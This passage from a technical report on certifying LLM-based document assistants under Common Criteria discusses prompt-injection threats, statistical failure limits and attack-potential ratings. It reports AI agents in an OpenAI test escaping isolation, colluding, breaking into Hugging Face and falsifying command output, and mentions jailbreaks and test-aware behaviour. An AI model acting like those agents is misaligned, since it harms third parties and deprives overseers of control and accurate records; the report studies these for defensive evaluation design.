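The model class determines which entries a profile needs. For example, Kiribuchi and colleagues include adversarial fine-tuning, for which they found no counterpart in the NIST taxonomy. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this to an open-weight model, but if the model is hosted and its vendor offers no fine-tuning, an outsider would first have to steal the weights. More generally, Berghoff and colleagues said in 2020 that an analysis of the whole AI supply chain may have to be adapted to the application, or at least to its broader class.

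### When the attacker is an authorised user

The threats in the table concern the model's security, meaning attacks on the product or its data. Protecting people from the model is a separate matter of safety, because a model can harm people even when nobody has attacked it. The ANSSI analysis covers only the cybersecurity of AI systems. It excludes offensive uses of AI on the grounds that academic papers and other frameworks already cover them well.

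In misuse, the harm comes from a customer. For example, someone with a valid account might ask a hosted model to write code for breaking into another company. The threat can be written even though this person is an authorised user, since one of the examples in Common Criteria is a system administrator who violates users' privacy. But the administrator is abusing access to information that the product exists to protect, whereas the customer is using the model for its everyday function of writing code, and the victim may have no connection with the product.

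Sign-on and access rights don't help much here, because the customer is who they claim to be and has paid for the service. A security consultant might send the same request to test a client's network, so the model or a filter in the product has to infer the purpose from the text, perhaps along with what the vendor knows about the account.

A profile can cover misuse in two ways. Its writers can treat the dangerous capability as the asset, so that the threat is a user obtaining working attack code without the vendor's permission. Or they can write an organisational security policy, for example that the service refuses to help with a list of activities. Such policies can come from the organisation that runs the product's operating environment, or from legislators and regulators. A policy is probably the better choice for most kinds of misuse, because the writers don't have to pretend that the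 victim's network is an asset inside the evaluation. Evaluators can check whether the product follows the list, but whoever wrote the list has to judge whether it prevents much harm.

Misuse adds little to the document assistant's profile because a dishonest employee can already read the mailbox and send email. The assistant would make a leak faster but would not give the employee any new access.

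### When the product is the threat agent

A model may also take a harmful action that neither its user nor an attacker asked for. The clearest example so far is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as AI agents, could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Although no one had told them to, the agents got out of the environment OpenAI had built to isolate them, reached the internet, and used credentials they found there to break into Hugging Face's production systems.

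The agents were trying to pass the test, which was unusually difficult. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart, and about 700 that joined the attack. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. The investigators had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report.

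The definition of a threat seems wide enough to include a model taking actions that nobody requested. Common Criteria lists "computer processes" among its threat agents, and ISO/IEC applies the 2026 edition to risks from non-human activities. But a profile relies on the product and its surroundings to counter threats, so an objective such as "the assistant takes no action that the employee did not request" relies on the model to protect people from itself. An ordinary profile doesn't provide for this, because it is written on the assumption that somebody or something other than the product will exploit the product's weaknesses.

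One solution is to move the model outside the evaluation boundary. It can then be a threat agent like any other process, and the rest of the product has to contain it. But then nobody would evaluate the model, and the customer's certificate would cover only the rest of the product, such as a mail connector.

It makes more sense to keep the model inside the boundary and assign the security objective to the software that carries out its requests. The threat is that the model requests an action the employee did not ask for. Operating systems similarly don't rely on a program to stay out of other users' files. The permission checks then have to hold whatever the model produces, and evaluators can test them by conventional methods. They should assume a capable opponent, because the agents at OpenAI found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in the software around them.

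This arrangement contains only actions. A false statement in a summary goes straight to the employee without passing through any permission check.

The incident also affects how a profile should describe the model as a threat agent. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. If investigators with more than a thousand transcripts can disagree about motive, a profile shouldn't depend on it. Profile writers can be more definite about opportunity, meaning the model's tools and permissions. They should also say whether the threat comes from one running copy or from many that can communicate.

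Finally, OpenAI reports that in later tests the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software. The company measured this itself, in one kind of test, but the result supports evaluating the whole configured product rather than the weights alone.

### How assumptions can empty a profile

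An assumption about how a product is used can relieve the product of countering nearly any threat. Suppose that the profile for document assistants lists hostile instructions and unrequested actions among its threats, then assumes that operators review every action before it takes effect. Evaluators must treat this as true. An attentive operator would notice a strange email and stop it, so the operating environment counters both threats, and the written rationale is complete without any defence in the product itself. An assistant that obeyed every instruction in every document could pass, but its certificate would be accurate only for companies whose staff caught every action that should be stopped.

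Real reviewers miss things. ANSSI lists human failure among its main risk scenarios, and warns that people who lack training may rely too much on automation and fail to notice when an AI system behaves abnormally. Even specialists can see a warning and misjudge it. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

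Reviewers also depend on an accurate record. METR found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents falsified the output of some of their own commands. These were small trials, apparently aimed at the automated scorer rather than at people. OpenAI, however, states that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but a profile writer can conclude from either that reviewers need a record from software that the model can't alter.

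Other assumptions remove a threat by ruling out the use for which people would buy the product. Common Criteria gives the example that the product "will not be connected to an untrusted network", which is reasonable for a machine in a locked room. The equivalent for the document assistant would be that employees give it only documents from trustworthy senders. This would remove the main threat, but the assistant is meant to read incoming documents, and many of those come from strangers.

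The standard says only that evaluating a profile helps to detect unrealistic assumptions, which can then become unacceptable. It doesn't define "unrealistic" at that point. A workable test would accept an assumption if it meets four conditions:

1. It concerns something outside the boundary of the product, as the standard already requires.
2. A particular person or organisation can make it true, and the customer can check that they have.
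3. An attacker can't make it false by way of the product's own outputs.
4. If it fails once, the product still does something to limit the harm.

The profile can assume that the company's sign-on system identifies users correctly, because the system lies outside the boundary, the IT department runs it and can audit it, and nothing in a document the assistant reads can change who has signed in. If an impostor does get in, the assistant can still ask for a second confirmation before it sends anything to an unfamiliar address.

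The assumption that operators review every action fails three of the four conditions. An employer can confirm that somebody clicked a button, but not that they read the screen. A hostile document could also cause the model to describe a malicious email as a routine reply, and if the employee believes the description, the product has no other defence.

The profile can keep part of the assumption if the product handles the rest. The assistant holds any email to a new recipient and shows the employee the address and text, taken from the outgoing message rather than from the model's description of it. The remaining assumption is that employees read both when asked. An employer can train employees to do this and check with trial messages, and requests should be rare enough that employees take them seriously.

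The fourth condition is stricter than ordinary practice. Common Criteria's examples include an objective for the operational environment that administrators are not malicious, and few products could do much to counter a malicious administrator. Profile writers could reasonably limit this condition to assumptions that would otherwise be the only defence against a listed threat.

### Threats and objectives for the document assistant

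The table below covers threats that arise while the assistant is running. A full profile would add poisoning, extraction of training data and theft of weights. The tracing rules in Common Criteria require at least one objective for every row and do not allow objectives for the product to support assumptions.

| Threat or assumption | Objectives for the assistant | Objectives for the surroundings |
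|---|---|---|
| Threat: an outsider puts instructions in a document, and the assistant emails mailbox contents to the outsider | Treat instructions in documents as text, not as orders; hold email to new recipients for approval | The company trains employees to read approval requests |
| Threat: with no attacker involved, the model searches the mailbox or sends email beyond what the employee asked | Enforce the employee's permissions on every search and email; hold email to new recipients for approval; log each action where the model cannot alter the record | The company trains employees to read approval requests, and checks the log |
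| Threat: an outsider sends a document that keeps the assistant working indefinitely | Cap the work that one document can cause | None needed |
| Threat: a supplier hides text in a contract so that the assistant's summary understates the price, and the employee accepts it | None | None |
| Assumption: the person using the assistant is the employee | None (the standard forbids it) | The company's sign-on system identifies employees correctly |
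| Assumption: employees read the address and text before they approve an email | None (the standard forbids it) | The company trains employees to read approval requests |

The log can't prevent an unrequested search. It still counts towards countering the threat, because Common Criteria accepts timely detection as a way of reducing the effects of an attack if it leads to action, so the company also has to check the log.

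The row about the contract has no objectives. The objectives in the other rows protect against a search, an email or wasted computing time, and a threat that involves none of these is easy to overlook. In this case the assistant summarises a document as the employee asked, and the employee does the damage by believing the summary. An evaluator who applied the tracing rules would reject the profile until its writers had dealt with this row.

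The writers could add an objective for the assistant to show the original passage beside every price it reports. They could also add an objective for the environment, requiring somebody to read the contract itself before the company signs it. This is a fair requirement, since many companies already do it and hidden text in the contract can't prevent it. The writers could even delete the threat. The table would then be complete and the evaluator could not object under the tracing rules, but employees would be no safer.

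The tracing doesn't expose every weakness. In the row on hostile instructions, the approval step applies only to new recipients. If the outsider is a supplier the employee writes to every week, the assistant can send the stolen messages without approval. The permission checks may not help either, since the employee is allowed to search the mailbox and write to that supplier. In that case, the only remaining defence is for the model to treat the supplier's instructions as text rather than as commands, which a language model will sometimes fail to do.

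## Requirements for systems that fail at some rate

The functional requirements in an ordinary protection profile describe what a product must do every time. The firewall element on filtering rules does not permit a rule that works on only 99.9% of packets. If a laboratory finds one packet that gets past a rule it should have matched, the firewall fails the evaluation until its developer fixes the fault.

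One of the document assistant's objectives is to treat instructions in documents as text and not as orders. No developer can promise this for every document, so every product would fail an absolute requirement. A vague requirement, such as "shall resist hostile instructions", would leave each laboratory to decide how much resistance is enough. Profile writers need a requirement that states how many failures are allowed and how laboratories will check.

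### Determinism and two ways around it

ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for 1 October in Rome, argues that Common Criteria rests on determinism, the principle that a product given input X will produce a predictable, repeatable output Y. Language models choose their words partly at random, so they can treat the same document differently on two runs. This especially undermines the assurance requirements on development, under which the developer describes how the product behaves, and those on tests, under which evaluators check that description. The abstract calls traditional evaluation methods difficult, if not impossible, to apply.

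Randomness is probably a smaller problem than predicting how the assistant will treat inputs that evaluators haven't tested. A vendor can reduce randomness until the assistant gives nearly the same answer to the same document every time, but evaluators would still not know how it treats the next document. An evaluator who tests a few addresses on each side of a firewall rule learns about all the others, because the code that compares addresses treats them alike, whereas changing a few words in a language model's input can change the outcome. Common Criteria also already allows for some randomness. Its 2022 catalogue of functional requirements contains families for random bit generation and for generating random numbers, where a repeatable output would be a fault.

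The presenters propose two pathways. The first is a long-term change to the standard, in which profiles would include supplemental functional packages. These are reusable sets of functional requirements, and they would define guardrails for probabilistic outputs. The second is a strategy for certifying products now, at EAL2, under the existing rules. It treats the language model as a component that enforces none of the product's security requirements and isolates it inside a trusted boundary. Conventional software, which the presenters call a mediator, stands between the model and everything that matters for security. The developer must explain why the model can't bypass or tamper with the mediator, and evaluators look for vulnerabilities in it.

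In the document assistant, the mail connector would be the mediator. The requirement to hold email to new recipients for approval can stay absolute because ordinary code enforces it. This pathway is realistic, but a mediator can enforce only what a fixed rule can decide, so it can't prevent misleading summaries or leaks to a regular supplier. For these cases, the profile has to require something of the model itself, as in the first pathway. The abstract gives no example of a probabilistic guardrail, but profile writers already have one from another field.

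### Error limits for unlocking a phone

Fingerprint and face recognition also fail at some rate. Two readings of the same finger are never identical, so the software measures how similar they are and accepts a match if the score is above a cut-off. As a result, it occasionally accepts a stranger's finger or rejects the owner's. The Biometrics Security international Technical Community (BIO-iTC), a counterpart of the group that wrote the firewall module, has written requirements for these errors in a module that extends the profile for mobile devices.

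BIO-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026) limits wrongful acceptances to 0.01% and wrongful rejections to 5%. A developer may promise lower rates in the security target, but not higher. The upper end of a confidence interval of at least 80% must fall within each limit, so a measured rate just under the limit isn't enough. These figures come from a draft of version 2.1, while Common Criteria's *Biometrics Security* lists version 2.0, of March 2025, as the published release. The changes proposed for 2.1 in BIO-iTC's *Proposed Draft of the Biometric iTC PP-Module & Supporting Document* (2026), which was open for comment until February, mainly concern the rating of attacks and stronger tests with fakes, not these two limits.

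The module contains both limits because either would be easy to meet alone. A phone could avoid admitting strangers by rejecting every finger, for example. The module also sets absolute requirements, such as that the phone must not send unencrypted biometric data outside its security boundary. It allows no exceptions here because ordinary software can meet this requirement.

BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2022), written for version 1.1, includes a worked example in its test procedure. A developer claims a false acceptance rate of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, and a false rejection rate of at most 5% with 80% confidence. Each transaction consists of up to five attempts to unlock a phone with an index finger or thumb. To support the false acceptance claim, the developer needs at least 30,000 impostor transactions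 with no false acceptances.

To test the first claim, the developer collects fingerprints from 174 people and compares each person's with the stored templates of the other 173, which gives 30,102 impostor comparisons. To test the second, each person tries once to unlock their own template, and five of the 174 may fail. Five failures give a measured rate of 2.9%, with an upper bound of 4.5%.

The 30,102 comparisons are not fully independent, because they all involve the same 174 people. If one person's fingerprint resembles many others, it affects hundreds of comparisons. BIO-iTC accepts this loss of information by common agreement. If the software treats both directions of a comparison as the same, BIO-iTC allows the developer to count only one, and the example would then need 246 people.

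The laboratory does not repeat the developer's tests. For the error rates, BIO-iTC tells evaluators to rely solely on the developer's performance report, reasoning that the module doesn't cover sensitive uses such as payments and that the phone limits consecutive failed attempts. Evaluators check whether the developer tested objectively and repeatably. The report must describe the test subjects by age, sex and ethnic background. It must also state the temperature, whether testing took place indoors, the time between enrolment and verification, the rules for discarding bad samples, and how many were discarded. The report will usually be confidential, so a buyer sees the promised error rate but not the description of the test subjects.

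These details define the population to which the error rate applies. A rate measured on office workers with clean, dry hands could be lower than the rate on a building site. BIO-iTC recommends choosing subjects who match the intended users, but it lists a developer's own employees as a possible source.

### Fake fingerprints and faces

The limits above concern strangers who try their own finger. Protection against fakes is an optional part of the module. At the lowest level of protection, the phone may accept up to 15% of presentations of any one type of fake. At the higher levels, BIO-iTC sets the limit at 7%, which is still 700 times the limit for strangers.

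The laboratory runs its own tests with fakes and treats the phone as a black box. Different laboratories might think of different fakes and reach different verdicts, so BIO-iTC publishes collections of recipes, called toolboxes, for eyes, faces, fingerprints and veins. The evaluator must carry out every recipe that applies to the phone's sensor. According to the BIO-iTC instructions of October 2024, this takes three fakes from each of three test subjects, and the evaluator presents each fake to the phone ten times. The phone passes for a fake if it accepts that fake at most once. If it accepts the fake twice, the evaluator tries up to ten more times, and the phone fails if it accepts the fake a third time.

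This procedure gives no confidence bound, and it is lenient towards a single good fake. A fake that worked 15% of the time would go undetected about 60% of the time, and one that worked 30% of the time would go undetected about 16%. To show with 95% confidence that a fake works less than 15% of the time, the evaluator would need 19 presentations in a row without an acceptance. The pass rule also doesn't suit the 7% limit, since one acceptance in ten is already 10%.

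A second stage makes up for some of this. The evaluator takes the fakes that worked best, or makes better ones, and has one week to beat the limit. They can change the material, pick a test subject whose veins show more clearly, or practise holding the fake at the right distance. They also search for new types of fake published since the toolbox came out. When they find one, they report it to BIO-iTC, which can usually publish an updated toolbox within two weeks.

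BIO-iTC asks for a statistical bound on accidental failures over a described population. For attacks, it asks for tests using a standard toolbox of recipes, followed by a week of trying to improve on them. Profile writers for AI models could borrow the whole arrangement, including the separate toolbox, which can be updated without the long wait for a revised profile. But as with any published list of attacks, they couldn't rely on the toolbox alone.

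### The planned AI requirements in ISO/IEC 26160

The biometric requirements are extended requirements, which means they come from outside the standard catalogue. ISO (2020) also published a standard for evaluating recognition performance, ISO/IEC 19989-2, separately from Common Criteria.

For AI, similar work has started in ISO/IEC 26160. Its scope has three parts: notes on how assurance requirements apply to AI, notes on work units (the individual steps of the evaluators' manual), and an extended class of functional requirements for AI. With such a class, each group of profile writers would not have to invent its own wording. However, the document "provides" the notes but only "considers" the functional requirements, which is a weaker commitment. The published scope also contains nothing about error rates or confidence levels.

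The project began on 3 February 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record at DIN, the German standards body. In June it was at stage 20.00, meaning it was registered in the work programme as a new project, and the working group had prepared a draft. National bodies still have to comment and vote before publication. Until then, anyone writing an AI profile has to work out the numbers themselves, although Chinese standards for generative AI already set numerical pass marks.

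### How many trials a limit requires

Suppose that an assistant fails on a share p of documents, and a laboratory runs n independent trials. The chance that it sees no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so the laboratory solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and gets

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 30,000 comparisons in the fingerprint example. To show a rate below 0.1%, a laboratory needs 2,995 trials without a failure, and a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials.

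The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the particular model. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% will pass 5% of the time by luck. If its vendor can retest it with new trials after each failed attempt, the model has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A profile should therefore require vendors to disclose every attempt, including those at other laboratories.

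The opposite error, rejecting a product that meets the requirement, is more common. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials to support a claim, but it rejects many acceptable products. Running more trials and allowing a few failures reduces this problem. Every row of this table supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

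| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 75% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99% |

The laboratory has to choose a row before it starts. If it begins with 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then moves to the next row, a bad model gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

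The number of people limits the sample size in fingerprint tests. A laboratory can test a language model on 10,000 documents without any volunteers, so the sample size depends mainly on the computing budget. Finding 10,000 documents that differ from one another is harder. If a laboratory produces 3,000 test documents by filling in 30 templates, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the laboratory has run only 30 trials. The upper bound is then about 9.5% rather than 0.1%.

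### Why the bound fails against attackers and after changes in use

The calculation assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the test inputs, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that source. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failure can keep trying. If a product fails on 0.1% of attack emails, and each attempt is independent, 1,000 emails have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance reaches 95% after 2,995 emails, which is also the number of failure-free trials a laboratory needs to certify the 0.1% limit.

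A phone avoids this by locking and requiring the password after a few failed attempts, so a thief gets one transaction, with a 0.01% chance of getting in, instead of thousands. The document assistant has no equivalent, because it is supposed to keep reading incoming mail. The vendor could block a sender after several suspicious documents, but senders can easily change their addresses.

Attackers who learn from their attempts can do more damage than the measured failure rate suggests. A failure rate of 0.05% has at least two possible explanations. The assistant might fail at random on one in 2,000 attempts, whatever the hostile document says, or it might resist 1,999 wordings every time and obey the 2,000th every time. A test that draws wordings at random would measure the same failure rate for both assistants. But an attacker who can try wordings on their own account could find the one that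 always works on the second assistant and reuse it at will, while the first would still fail only once in 2,000 attempts.

Changes in use can push the failure rate above the certified limit even without an attacker. Suppose a company opens an office abroad, 2% of its documents are now in a language the test didn't include, and the assistant fails on one in ten of these. Those failures alone add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, twice the certified limit, although the product is the same. A model that can tell a test from real use could also behave better during the test, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

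A statistical limit is still useful for the attacks most employees will encounter, which are often copies of known attacks sent to many people at once. Against a skilled attacker, a profile needs Common Criteria's existing approach of rating the effort a successful attack takes.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

At a large vendor, an assistant might read a million documents a day, so a failure that occurs once in a million documents would happen about once a day. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks from a much smaller test.

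For each query, they estimate the probability that the model would produce the bad behaviour, instead of only checking whether it did so on one run. They call this the elicitation probability. They can estimate it by running the query many times. If the concern is one particular output, they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, even when it is far too small to observe in repeated runs. They then study how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

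As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them, p, tends to rise so that −log(−log p) is roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the exponent of p by about the same factor. In an invented example, the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10^−9 and the worst in a thousand has 10^−6, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst query in ten thousand will have a probability of 10^−4, the worst in a hundred thousand about 0.2%, and the worst in a million about 1.7%. A laboratory that ran each of its thousand queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

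Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict whether several kinds of bad behaviour would emerge, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. These forecasts are more informative than a simple count, and they partly address the problem of the 2,000th wording because they estimate how bad the worst input is as well as the average one.

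The forecast has weaknesses as the basis for a pass or fail verdict. The straight line is an empirical pattern, and a flaw that only a particular phrase triggers, such as one planted by poisoning, might not follow it. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so an attacker who searches deliberately will reach the worst inputs sooner than predicted. And the calculation for very small probabilities requires the model's word probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide. Profile writers could reasonably require a forecast as supporting evidence and have the laboratory investigate if it is high, while basing the verdict on counted trials.

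### A requirement for the document assistant

A leak to a regular supplier bypasses the approval step, so the profile needs a limit on how often the model itself gives way. Modelled on the biometric module, the requirement could be worded as follows:

> When the employee asks for a summary of a document from the hostile pool, the assistant shall send an email in no more than 0.1% of trials. When the employee asks a question about a document from the ordinary pool, the assistant shall fail to answer correctly in no more than 5% of trials. Both limits apply to the 95% upper confidence bound.

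The ordinary pool consists of letters, contracts, invoices, spreadsheets and scanned pages, in the languages listed in the security target and in roughly the proportions that customers receive. The laboratory collects these documents and keeps them from the vendor until the test. To make the hostile pool, it takes documents of the same kinds and inserts an instruction to forward mailbox contents to a supplier the test employee regularly corresponds with. People write several hundred such instructions, using different approaches, and software varies the wording and position. For every trial, the laboratory draws a document and an instruction at random and starts a fresh session with the certified settings.

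Failures on the hostile pool are easy to count because summarizing never requires sending an email. Any email that leaves the connector is a failure, whatever it contains. The laboratory doesn't have to judge intent or use a second language model to grade the answers. For the ordinary pool, the questions should have answers that anyone can check, such as the due date on an invoice. This second limit has the same purpose as the one on wrongful rejections. Without it, a vendor could pass with an assistant that refuses to read anything suspicious, even when that includes half of the employee's real mail.

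The laboratory runs 10,600 trials on the hostile pool, slightly more than the table requires, and allows up to five failures. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.02% is likely to pass. On the ordinary pool, 500 trials are enough, and the laboratory allows up to 16 wrong answers.

The profile should explain the choice of a 0.1% limit. If a company expects 2,000 hostile documents of this kind in a year, an assistant at the limit would leak messages about twice. A law firm might find that unacceptable and ask for 0.01%, which would require ten times as many trials. Whoever sets the limit also has to consider how much harm one leak would do, which the trials can't measure.

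The laboratory can run these trials through an ordinary account, so unlike biometric evaluators, it doesn't need to rely on the vendor's own report. But the vendor's servers will have received every test document, so each evaluation needs new documents and instructions. Writing the several hundred instructions by hand is the expensive part, and because the laboratory's staff write them, the certified rate applies only to the kinds of attack they thought of.

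## Rating the attacker a model must withstand

Common Criteria evaluators rate the skilled attackers whom a failure limit doesn't cover by estimating the effort an attack takes and converting it into points. The total is the attack potential, and a profile specifies how much of it a product must withstand.

### The points and the bands

Evaluators use a table in their manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), to give an attack a value for each of five factors. They then add up the values.

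| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
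| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time includes the time spent finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of the type of product being attacked, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. Restricted knowledge is what a developer shares with other firms under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical knowledge is limited to a few individuals. Opportunity is rated easy if the attacker needs less than a day's access and fewer than ten samples of the product, and difficult if they need at least a month's access or a hundred samples. Motivation adds no points, because it is hard to derive a probability of attack from it.

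The total falls into one of five bands. If an attack succeeds, its band determines which of the standard's five vulnerability-analysis components, VAN.1 to VAN.5, the product can still meet.

| Points | Attack potential needed | Components the product still meets |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.1, VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.1 to VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.1 to VAN.4 |
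| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The names are easy to misread, because a product that a Moderate attack can break is resistant only to Enhanced-Basic attackers, the level VAN.3 requires. A product fails if even one attack succeeds from a band no higher than the one it must resist. In an example from Common Criteria, a developer claims VAN.5, but an attack rated at 21 points succeeds against the product. The attack needs High potential, which VAN.5 requires the product to resist, so the evaluation fails.

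These values come from a table in the 2022 manual's annex on vulnerability assessment. That annex was informative, but it is normative, meaning binding, in the edition that ISO/IEC published in May 2026. Profile writers should take their numbers from the edition that their certification body applies. In either edition, the numbers are conventions. According to the 2022 text, nobody has proved them mathematically, and they may need adjusting for particular technologies.

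### How an AI tool can change the document assistant's rating

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to make the document assistant forward messages from the mailbox. Finding the attack takes an expert a month and requires product details that the vendor shares with customers under a non-disclosure agreement. The attacker needs brief access and an ordinary computer. Later, an AI tool comes out that helps a proficient person find the same attack in a week.

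| Factor | Expert working alone | Proficient person with an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | One month: 4 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **14 (Moderate)** | **8 (Basic)** |

With 14 points, the assistant meets VAN.3, the component that EAL4 includes, but with 8 it fails all five VAN components. The rating no longer holds because attackers improved, even though the vendor has not changed the weights, prompt or filters. The certificate can stay on the public list for five years.

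The assistant would have lost VAN.3 even if the tool had only saved time or only replaced the expert, because either change alone would have lowered the total to 11. Fourteen is the lowest score in the band for VAN.3, so a product that scores 14 has no margin. To ensure that a product keeps VAN.3 after losing six points, a profile would have to require a starting score of 20, which is the minimum for VAN.4.

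The result also depends on how evaluators classify the AI tool. Equipment is standard if an attacker can readily get it, for example by downloading it. It is specialised if it takes some effort or expense to acquire, and bespoke if it is very expensive or its distribution is controlled. If the tool is specialised, the second attack scores 12. If its developer offers it only to a few approved testers, it is bespoke and the attack scores 15, which is Moderate again. The assistant's rating could therefore drop from Moderate to Basic when another company opens its model to the public.

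Ordinary products also become less resistant when somebody publishes a good attack tool, and the manual mentions freely distributed tools that need little expertise. A single AI release could help attackers against many kinds of product at once. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) lists agentic AI as a new topic for estimating how long it takes to find and exploit a software vulnerability. He chairs the attack-rating group at GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and devices.

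A profile can't prevent a rating from lapsing, but it can make the lapse visible. Each rating should state its date and the AI tools the laboratory used, which should be the best publicly available. The vendor could then commission a new rating at fixed intervals or when a much stronger tool appears. This would cost far less than a full evaluation, because the evidence about design and documentation would still be valid.

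### ISO/IEC 25959 and the planned table for deep learning

The general table has a well-established adaptation for smartcards. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, interprets the manual using experience from smartcard evaluations. It supports the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. ISO/IEC 25959 is intended to do something similar for deep learning, the family of methods behind image recognisers and language models.

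The British Standards Institution published the original proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. It concerns image recognition for uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, though other fields may use it too. Part of the argument for it is laboratories' workload. Evaluators have to search public sources for known weaknesses, and from 2022 to 2024 researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. No laboratory can work through that many papers in an evaluation that should last a few months. It could skip attacks beyond the assumed attacker's ability if it knew how to score them, but the general table has no guidance on attacks against deep learning.

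The proposal would restate the five factors in terms that researchers already report: how many queries the attack needs, how much time on graphics processors (GPUs), whether the attacker has black-box or white-box access, and how noticeable the altered input is. It would also explain how to match the four levels of attacker to the three levels of assurance in EU law, which are basic, substantial and high. BSI illustrates these with three products:

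- For an image recogniser in personal use with little at stake, the laboratory considers only attackers who know almost nothing about the product or about deep learning. It leaves out attacks that involve training a model.
- For an automated checkout, where a shopper could put a sticker on an expensive item so that it registers as a cheap one, the laboratory concentrates on attacks that people have demonstrated with physical objects.
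- For a self-driving car, the laboratory assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the defences. It also checks whether attacks that work on digital images could survive changes of camera angle and lighting.

This scheme saves a lot of work for cameras, because many attacks on image files fail in the physical world. It doesn't save that work for the document assistant, because an attacker can send it the altered file directly. Excluding attacks that involve training a model is also less safe than it looks, because beginners who can't train one themselves might have a coding assistant do it.

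The standard is still some way from publication. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), the project was at an early stage, the working draft, and its scope remained image recognition. ICCC's abstract for a talk at the Rome conference on 1 October is broader, with a focus on threats to language models and the emerging field of agentic AI. It describes a team of eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States who are developing realistic attack scenarios, and raises the possibility of new projects to try out the ratings on an example target of evaluation.

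That trial matters because evaluators need to agree. If two laboratories rated the same attack on the document assistant at 9 and 14 points, the first would fail the product completely and the second would certify it at VAN.3. The trial would show how often this happens.

### Measured effort against deployed safeguards

Points are only as accurate as the estimates of time and skill behind them, and few measurements have been published for AI models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, includes some. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for a whole range of harmful requests, here about biological misuse. Finding one took about ten minutes of expert work for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.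 The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

This is about a fortyfold increase, and probably a real obstacle to casual misuse. Yet both models get the same score in the attack-potential table. An attack by one expert with public knowledge, unlimited access and standard equipment scores 6 points, and taking up to a day adds nothing. Also needing an expert in biology raises the total to 8, which is still Basic.

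The table can also be used in reverse to find how long an attack would have to take. Suppose the attacker is again a single expert with public knowledge and standard equipment, who practises on their own account and needs only brief access to the victim's assistant. Those factors add up to 7 points, so the remaining points must come from elapsed time.

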